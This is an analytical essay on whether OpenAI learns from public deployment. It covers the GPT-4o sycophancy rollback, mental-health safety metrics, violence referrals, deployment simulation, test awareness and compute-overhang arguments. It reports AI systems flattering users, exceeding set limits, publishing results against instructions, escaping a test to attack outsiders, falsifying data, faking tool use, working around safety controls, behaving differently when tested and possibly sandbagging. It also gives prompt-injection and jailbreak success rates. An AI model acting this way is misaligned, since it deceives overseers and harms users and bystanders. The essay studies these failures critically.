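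Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though others were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

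OpenAI monitored users' feedback and its own data over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

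The company was also fairly open about its mistake. At first it said little more than that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, an explanation the software developer Simon Willison called relatively thin. Willison (2025) was delighted with the second explanation and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

The episode is mixed evidence for the claim that OpenAI learns from public use. Wide use showed how serious the flattery was, and OpenAI could undo the update within days. But its staff already knew of the risk and had not tested for it, and the small trial had misled them because it measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to block launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good, and to let volunteers try some updates first. It also admitted that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance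 part of its release process.

When GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI still had no release test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT or for ChatGPT's answers to people with signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI later created these tests and reported that the August model gave acceptable answers in 51% of the emotional reliance cases and 27% of the mental health cases. The cases were deliberately hard, so the model did better in normal use. Even so, OpenAI took five months after its admission to release a model that it had tested and improved in these areas.

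### Users in distress

OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the flattery episode was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Almost three years after the chatbot's launch, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave an initial estimate of how many users might be in serious trouble. It also compares the updated GPT-5 with two earlier models. In the table, the clinicians' column shows how much less often GPT-5 gave undesired answers than GPT-4o, and the last column shows the share of GPT-5's answers that were acceptable in automated tests.

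| Signs in the conversation | Users in a week | Messages | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers | Automated tests: August to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The percentages are small, but ChatGPT had at least 800 million weekly users. The Cyberbullying Research Center calculated that about 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania and more than 1.2 million discussed suicide. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

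False alarms could also distort the estimates. If 700 people in a million showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms, more than the number of real cases. OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty and said its figures might change materially.

The figures also do not show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. Some people in distress may turn to it for help, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who do not use a chatbot. The estimates indicate how many people a bad answer could hurt, which is reason enough to test for such answers before a release.

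More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the update. OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in real use. But the company wrote those standards, trained the model on them and used them to grade the results, so part of the gain may reflect how well the model had learned them. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

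Before OpenAI published any numbers, families had sued over the deaths of minors who, they alleged, had been driven to suicide after talking to chatbots. The Decoder noted that those incidents came before the October changes. By February 2026 a California court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts came out in court. If the allegations are true, people were seriously harmed before the company fixed these answers.

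The fix was incomplete in long conversations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of challenging long conversations.

Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described new tests in which the danger became clear only gradually. A harmless-looking request may mean something different if the user hinted at suicide an hour earlier. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take such hints into account, and safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. If that means 50% more safe responses than before, the earlier system responded safely in at most two-thirds of those conversations. These tests differed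 from October's, and the gap between the results shows how much they depend on which conversations OpenAI chooses to test.

Warning signs can also appear across several chats. To catch these, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes on earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others.

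The lesson seems to have carried over to later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reported in September that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and red teaming. It also responded more safely when the context was dangerous but the request itself was not. These results, too, are OpenAI's own measurements.

### Threats of violence

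In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reported that the province sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the shooter had used ChatGPT to plan the attack and that the company had detected the violent exchanges beforehand but had not told the police. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reported that Altman publicly apologised for not alerting the police to the chat logs.

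OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles suspicious accounts. Automated systems flag the accounts, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. Staff can ban the user, and they notify the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. A risk can meet this standard even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a time.

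OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. Any rise could have come from more people making threats, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

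One case OpenAI cited also shows how hard the outcomes are to judge. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They acted on information OpenAI had passed to the FBI. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

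On 30 October OpenAI announced tighter limits. ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and could end a chat if the user seemed fixated on hurting someone (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Teenagers would no longer get practical information about weapons, even if their questions looked harmless. It is too early to tell whether these measures work. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky had already welcomed OpenAI's plans for a separate teenage mode but asked for evidence that its safety commitments worked.

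OpenAI has promised to publish some evidence in a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company has been slow to provide regular statistics. In March 2022 it said it was exploring ways to share figures on safety incidents that year. It does publish some counts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, for example, lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation that the company sent to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. The company has promised that the new report will include "relevant data" and anonymised examples. Rijo noted that it has not committed to publishing the number of bans, referrals by country or the error rate of the system that guesses whether a user is under 18.

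## Could internal or limited testing have taught the same lessons?

OpenAI learned some lessons from public use that it could have learned earlier, such as the danger of a flattering chatbot. Other lessons emerged only because millions of people used the product in their own ways. Developers can study how a model behaves in several ways, which differ in what they can reveal and who gets hurt if something goes wrong.

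| Source | What it can detect | Scale | Realism | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory evaluations | Failures that someone thought to test for | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of runs | Low for invented scenarios, higher for replayed conversations | Nobody, if the test stays contained |
| Red teaming | Weaknesses that a determined attacker could exploit | A few experts, or thousands of automated attacks | Real techniques, artificial motives | Nobody, if the test stays contained |
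| Outside evaluators | Problems that the developer overlooked or played down | Often a few days and some thousands of runs | Much like laboratory tests | Nobody, if the test stays contained |
| Internal deployment | Failures during real and lengthy work | The developer's staff | High for coding and research, low for private life | The developer, and outsiders whom its systems can reach |
| Limited external access | Unfamiliar uses and customers' problems | Dozens of testers to a million users | High for the kinds of people admitted | Participants and those they deal with |
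| Full public release | Rare failures, mass effects and persistent misuse | Hundreds of millions of users | Complete | Users and bystanders |

Testing capable agents can endanger outsiders even if the developer never releases the model, because containment sometimes fails. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a secure OpenAI test, as Bensinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a milder case. An outside partner saw the model read files beyond its test environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

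Outside evaluators can contradict the developer, but they depend on it for access. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days. METR, which measures how well AI systems work on their own, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this estimate undercut Anthropic's more reassuring view of its new model. But the estimate was for a different internal model, and METR had tested only an early version of the one Anthropic released.

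### The arithmetic of rare failures

The best argument for learning from public release is statistical. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations, on average. If testers run 10,000 independent conversations that resemble ordinary use, their chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 10%. They would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. In 100 million conversations with the public, the failure would happen about 1,000 times.

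In each of those 1,000 failures, a person received a dangerous answer. The developer learns only from the failures it notices. If its monitoring catches one in ten, it will have 100 examples to study and will miss the other 900.

Laboratories can run large samples too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times and found that Astra falsified data in 17 of the runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing the behaviour. A small sample was enough to expose it in the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified data in 36 of 100 runs.

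Even so, some failures are too rare for any practical random sample to catch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) put the limit of its method at about one failure in 200,000 messages, and said that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, that failure would happen about 80 times a week.

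But testers can target the conversations where they expect a failure instead of sampling at random. Suppose the failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations happens only when a user hints at self-harm, and 1% of conversations contain such hints. Among those conversations, the failure occurs once in 1,000, so testers who run 10,000 of them should see it about ten times. Testers who didn't know where to look would need about a million random conversations to see it as often.

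Automated attackers extend the search for weaknesses. OpenAI tested Astra with attackers that talked to it over several turns, studied its answers and changed their approach. Astra passed at a given number of attempts only if it resisted every one. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 selected prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A random sample of ordinary conversations would contain few such attacks.

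A search does not show how often a failure will happen in normal use, because testers choose the cases for their difficulty. It also depends on somebody suspecting the right kind of failure. In the self-harm example, testers who had not thought of hints would still have to sample at random.

### A model that only OpenAI's staff used

A company can learn a lot about a model without releasing it to customers. When OpenAI tried out its long-running model on its own staff, it found failures that its tests had missed. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the model often kept trying when it met a restriction and sometimes exceeded the limits OpenAI had set, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

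OpenAI had built many of its safeguards to check one action at a time, but over hours or days of work, a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to something nobody would have approved. During the pause in access, the company turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor reviewed all the steps in a task together and could pause the task until the user had checked what was happening.

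Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then gave staff limited access to the model again and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI did not say how many failures occurred before or after the changes, so readers cannot judge the size of the improvement.

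OpenAI's view that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment" is fair if deployment includes use by a company's own staff. But the episode supports a period of monitored internal use before release, and it weakens the claim that a developer needs a public release to find such faults. If OpenAI had skipped internal use, its customers might have encountered the same failures on their own systems.

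However, during the trial the model published a result on a public site for a contest in training small language models, despite instructions to report it only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on its method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did no obvious damage, but it shows that mistakes made during internal use can still affect outsiders.

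OpenAI had applied the lesson more widely by the time it launched Astra in September. A version of Astra had to pass alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it more broadly as a coding agent. OpenAI based its monitoring system for customers on the internal one.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation is an attempt to learn, before a release, some of what public use would reveal. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Automated graders look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of known kinds. After the release, OpenAI can repeat the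 count on real conversations with the new model and check how well the simulation predicted it.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In their main trial, they forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the forecast before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model came out. They also tested the method retrospectively on earlier releases.

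The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's established test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13, about as often as a coin toss. The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

Some errors were much larger. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. It did better in the categories where behaviour had changed substantially. Those categories matter most for a release decision, but OpenAI cannot know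 in advance which they are.

Most of the large errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one; changes in what users asked mattered less. Williams and colleagues estimated that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error for GPT-5.4 to about a factor of 2.5. This suggests that when a new model resembles the last one, a developer can learn a good deal about its common failures without new users. The researchers caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

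For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applied the method to its own programmers' work, which is harder to simulate because an agent reads files, runs commands and changes things. It took 54,218 past tasks from staff who used Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation the same and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the final turn. Another language model imitated the tools' responses, using a reconstructed copy of the workspace, so neither model could damage a live system.

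A monitor then rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 means behaviour that is part of a wider misaligned plan.

| Result | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
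| Tasks with flags at severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys.

Some of the fall in flags may have occurred because misbehaviour was harder to see, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reported in the same system card that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI also cautioned that staff use differs from public use, and it treated the result mainly as evidence about risks inside the company.

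Simulation still depends on public release, because the ChatGPT version runs on conversations from earlier releases. Outsiders can instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. So even fairly old conversations are somewhat useful, and a developer does not need a new public experiment for every question.

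### Models that recognise tests

Any test loses value if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Developers were reporting this in 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025).

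The problem of models recognising tests had grown by 2026. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that Claude Mythos 5's test awareness was "significant, and not always verbalized". Apollo found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of its GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. In November OpenAI reported still more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

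These figures count only what models write down, and models can recognise far more tests than they mention. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it identified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests in every group. It also labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so the replayed chats looked almost exactly like real use. The Codex simulation was less convincing. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

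Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more clearly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

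A third possibility is that a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills. Mowshowitz suspects something like this in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results, where outside evaluators reached different conclusions. His suspicion is hard to test because a model that had not improved would get the same poor scores.

This is a serious argument for watching models in real use, but that use need not be public. Employees who ask an agent to repair software are giving it real work. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The behaviour came from attempts to finish users' tasks, and a test of a few thousand runs could easily miss something so rare.

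### The lessons that need the public

Developers can learn about flattery, overreaching agents and weak resistance to known attacks through internal use and well-designed tests. They have to use these methods to learn about the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Public release adds most when a question depends on how large numbers of people behave.

Psychological effects are the clearest example of what limited testing could miss. At OpenAI's estimated weekly rate of 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen volunteers would average fewer than one case a week, and about half of such trials would have none in a given week. With 10,000 volunteers, the average would be seven. Even if the chatbot doubled that to fourteen, researchers could not confidently rule out chance. They could recruit people already at risk, but that would mean exposing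 them to the suspected harm.

Simulated users solve part of the problem. OpenAI used them to test Astra in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where they reacted to what the model wrote. Astra gave more acceptable answers than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. Such tests measure how well the model responds, but they cannot show how months of conversation affect a person. Even public use can show this only with a comparison group, which OpenAI's 2025 estimates lacked.

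Finding unforeseen uses also requires outsiders, because employees and testers share many of the developer's assumptions. Old conversations are of limited help, since people have not yet asked for things that no model could do. But a developer may not need to release a model to everybody to find these uses. GPT-3 still had a waitlist for most of the time that OpenAI was discovering its unexpected misuses.

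Adaptive misuse is harder to study in a limited trial. Red teamers can copy a fraudster's methods, but they do not lose income when a safeguard works, so they have less reason to keep looking for a way around it. Vetting also keeps out the people whose behaviour the developer most needs to understand. After a public release, the developer can watch how real offenders respond to bans and refusals, although by then those offenders are using the model against other people.

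Releasing a model can teach a developer how outsiders will react to it. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the American government forced it to withdraw the model because of a reported jailbreak, as Mowshowitz recounted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Until then, he wrote, people had taken it for granted that experts could jailbreak any model if they cared enough. Anthropic could have looked for the jailbreak in internal testing, but it could not have tested how the government would respond.

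## Does releasing early prevent a sudden jump in capability?

OpenAI also argues that abilities held back for years may reach the public all at once. This argument would still apply even if OpenAI could learn everything it needed from private tests. Supporters of early release attribute the danger to overhang, a reserve that builds up until somebody suddenly uses it. But people use the word for at least three different reserves, and releasing a model affects each differently.

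### Spare chips, hidden abilities and neglected tools

Compute overhang is a reserve of computing power. If chips become cheap and plentiful before anyone knows how to build AGI, whoever finds the method can immediately train a very large model or run many copies of it. Releasing a chatbot does not in itself shrink this reserve, and may enlarge it if the chatbot's success pays for more chips.

A trained model may also have abilities that nobody has discovered yet, since the same model can often do more with better instructions, tools or supporting software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got the same score with OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context, but only 62.7% with its own standard software.

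Public release works best against this kind of overhang because many people try using the models in many different ways. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) argues that finding out what the tools are good for takes a community of people exploring them. But some of those people will find dangerous abilities, possibly before OpenAI does.

Since January 2026 OpenAI has used "capability overhang" in yet another sense, for abilities that the public already has access to but rarely uses. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and what an ordinary user does with them. To measure the gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a reasoning model generates while it works out an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times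 as many. Even among active users of the version for large companies, 19% had never tried data analysis.

OpenAI concedes that this measure is imperfect. It compares heavy users with ordinary ones, and an ordinary user may have fewer hard problems. OpenAI's report described the gap as widening, but Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, wrote that experience and execution were closing it, according to Fortune (2026).

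The change in what "capability overhang" means matters more than the measurement. In the older sense it is a safety problem, whereas in the 2026 sense the ability is already on sale and the problem is lost productivity. Underused tools could cause a sudden shock only if millions of people and firms changed their habits at the same time. Altman said in August 2026 that he had expected much faster disruption after GPT-4 and had been wrong, because "the economy just has so much inertia", CTech reported.

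The new meaning also leads to a different policy on chips. In 2023, OpenAI worried about AGI arriving when too much computing power was available. It now says that AI's usefulness will scale directly with computing power and that every person, business and country needs access to a share of it. Closing the overhang therefore requires more computing power.

### The argument for short timelines and a slow takeoff

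OpenAI made the safety argument most directly in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It sorted possible futures by whether AGI arrives soon or late and whether the takeoff that follows is slow or fast. It said that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. They expected shorter timelines to make coordination easier and to leave less of a compute overhang.

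OpenAI gave this only a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The strongest models need enormous amounts of computing power. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, and outsiders can see them going up.
2. If developers reach AGI while they are already using nearly all the computing power they can get, they cannot quickly multiply it. If they reach AGI after a long delay, they may have a large reserve to draw on.
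3. Building early, while computing power is scarce, therefore makes progress after AGI slower and smoother.
4. Smooth progress is easier to make safe, partly because researchers can use each generation of AI to help control its successor.
5. Time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments can respond to effects they have seen.
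6. It can therefore make sense to reach AGI a few years sooner in exchange for a longer takeoff.

Scott Alexander (2023), a blogger sceptical of the argument, guessed in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* at a version that gives more weight to algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. He imagined an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could study and perhaps contain, and one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not survive. The aim is to have as much time as possible between the two. If human researchers have already found the easy improvements to algorithms, the weaker AI cannot use them to leap ahead. It would need far more computers, and somebody would notice it ordering them.

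Coordination may be easier if AGI arrives soon, because only a few companies are at the frontier now. They are mostly Western, their leaders acknowledge the dangers, and they need too much hardware to operate in secret. A decade's delay could bring in more companies, including some that care less about safety. But short timelines also leave less time to negotiate, and a company that hurries to reach AGI first gives its rivals a reason to hurry too.

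Even on a sympathetic reading of the argument, short timelines are a disadvantage. If a slow takeoff were equally likely either way, it would be better for AGI to arrive later, because everyone would have more years to prepare. Accepting shorter timelines makes sense only if delay would make the takeoff faster, and by enough to outweigh the lost years. A company also cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends largely on the technology. If a sudden jump will happen whatever anyone does, hurrying only makes it happen sooner. Even the safest of the four combinations of timeline and takeoff speed could be extremely dangerous.

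Readers of OpenAI's text on LessWrong, a discussion forum, disputed the second step. One pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would have spent far less on training than they could, so the overhang would be large. Another replied that OpenAI was probably comparing this with AGI reached after a long halt in research, when it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both can be right, because the size of the jump depends on how much computing power developers are using when they reach AGI and how much more they could get quickly. Reaching AGI early does not guarantee a small jump.

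All six steps concern building AI, and a company could build at full speed and use up the spare computing power without releasing anything. The argument for releasing early needs a further premise, that a jump in what the public can use is dangerous too. There is a good case for that, since schools, police forces and software makers cannot prepare for a model they have never heard of. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that superintelligence should be the main worry, made a similar argument in a World Bank presentation, saying that trying to keep AI out of most people's hands makes shocks much more sudden when they do occur.

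However, one company's secrecy may not lead to a large jump in publicly available capability if others soon release similar models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that in 2026 the best models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If a laboratory withheld a model for a year, the public would probably have a comparable one before the year ended. Withholding it would then add little safety, but it would also create little overhang. The comparison only covers models that companies have announced, though. If all the leading laboratories kept their models secret, their followers would have less to copy and might fall further behind.

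### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows the benefits and drawbacks release can have. It assumes that the computing power behind a developer's best model triples every year. OpenAI's total computing capacity has grown at about that rate. AI in Arabia's *OpenAI Bets on Human Adoption to Unlock AGI by 2026* reports a 9.5-fold increase in two years, or about 3.1 times a year. The rest of the example is invented. The table gives the computing power behind the best publicly available model, starting from 1.

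| Policy | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, 3x growth | 1 | 1 | 27 | 27x |
| Yearly releases, 3x growth | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3x |
| Yearly releases, 5x growth | 5 | 25 | 125 | 5x |

If capability triples every year, a lab that keeps its models secret for three years and then releases one presents the public with a single 27x jump. Yearly releases would reach the same level on the same date in three steps of 3x, so they are the smoother policy as long as releasing doesn't change the growth rate.

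But suppose the releases attract money, and growth rises from 3x to 5x a year. Each yearly step is then 5x, still far smaller than the 27x jump under secrecy. After three years the developer reaches 125x, which would take about 4.4 years (ln 125 / ln 3) at 3x growth. The public therefore sees smaller jumps than under secrecy but reaches 125x about 17 months sooner than it would at 3x growth. The developer could bring the steps back down to 3x by releasing a model about every eight months, but it would then have a third less time to study each one.

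The better policy depends on what causes the harm. If the harm comes mostly from people being surprised, three steps of 5x are better than one of 27x. If safety research takes a fixed number of years regardless of how good the available models are, the lost 17 months may matter more.

The example does not show how much ability each multiple adds, and computing power is a poor proxy for danger. It also rests on the assumption that releases cause all the extra growth. ChatGPT did draw rivals and capital into the field, but some would have come anyway, and the downside of release depends on how much it added.

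### Objections about money, chips and time

Alexander's main complaint was that releases "burn timeline", meaning that even chatbots that hurt nobody can bring dangerous AI closer by speeding up research. He noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would cut the time left for safety research from twenty years to eight. He suspected that they had overreacted, and the new forecast does not prove that OpenAI caused the change. But his reasoning points to the weak point in the growth example, which is that the benefit of small steps does not cancel the harm from faster growth.

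He also doubted that OpenAI was following its own logic. A developer that wanted society to adjust would release one model, then wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and was already preparing GPT-4. He thought the company was gradual only in that it did not save up its research for one secret release.

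A defender of speed can argue that a careful company should build a lead now so that it has time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. A two-year lead is more useful for studying an AI that can design weapons than for studying one that is rude. Alexander replied that no company had kept a lead. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and several companies had caught up with OpenAI within months. The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured in 2026 suggests this part of his argument has held up well.

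He was less sure how to value early time. The safety researchers he spoke to said that existing models already gave them plenty to do. They could probably do better work with stronger models, but most wanted to understand the current generation before the next arrived. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. These comments weaken the fifth step of the argument but don't refute it. A year with more dangerous systems could still be more valuable than an earlier year, but not by enough to justify giving up several early years to gain one later year.

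OpenAI's own plans for computing power have done the most to undermine this argument. In February 2024, a year after OpenAI had cited a smaller compute overhang as a reason to hurry, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the supply of AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely pointed out that if scarce chips are what will keep the takeoff slow, making chips abundant removes that limit. He thought Altman would never raise the full amount, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double annual spending on chip-making equipment.

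Altman stood by his plans. *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reports that he told critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why the effort would fail. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he said in August 2025 that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

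A larger fleet of chips makes a larger jump possible, even if the chips are already busy. A defender of OpenAI could reply that overhang means spare capacity, and that a company has none if it uses every chip as it arrives. Steady expansion might even be smoother than a shortage followed by a glut. But most of the chips that now answer customers' questions could be switched to other work. If OpenAI discovered a much better method, it could use a fleet built for hundreds of millions of users to train or run the new system.

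OpenAI could have slowed the takeoff more directly. In the same 2023 text, it suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. Such an agreement would keep each increase in capability small whether or not anyone released a model. But it would need rivals to cooperate, which is harder once they are all racing to build data centres.

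### Pauses in other technologies

If delay creates overhang, something similar should have happened to other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger tested this in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a study for AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely effects of AI. He went through several hundred graphs from two collections of historical data, looking for a clear trend that stopped for some outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then shot up again because the inputs had kept improving during the pause.

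The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, still fell slightly short of the old trend, and then stalled again. Heninger added that few people had put serious money into the record. With more at stake, somebody might have built a jet car sooner.

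Other cases fitted less well. Fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators both improved slowly and then rapidly, but for technical reasons specific to each technology. Prohibition stopped legal American brewing and distilling for 13 years while industry in general improved, yet Americans drank less after it than before. Heninger could not find price data to settle the matter.

He offered some tentative reasons why overhang might be rare. Governments seldom lift bans completely. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields during a ban, and although the money might return quickly afterward, the workers would take longer. A ban can also slow progress in the inputs, because their makers lose customers. AI accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, whereas racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines. He concluded that AI progress would probably resume at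 a similar or slower pace after a pause, though he still thought overhang plausible enough to consider.

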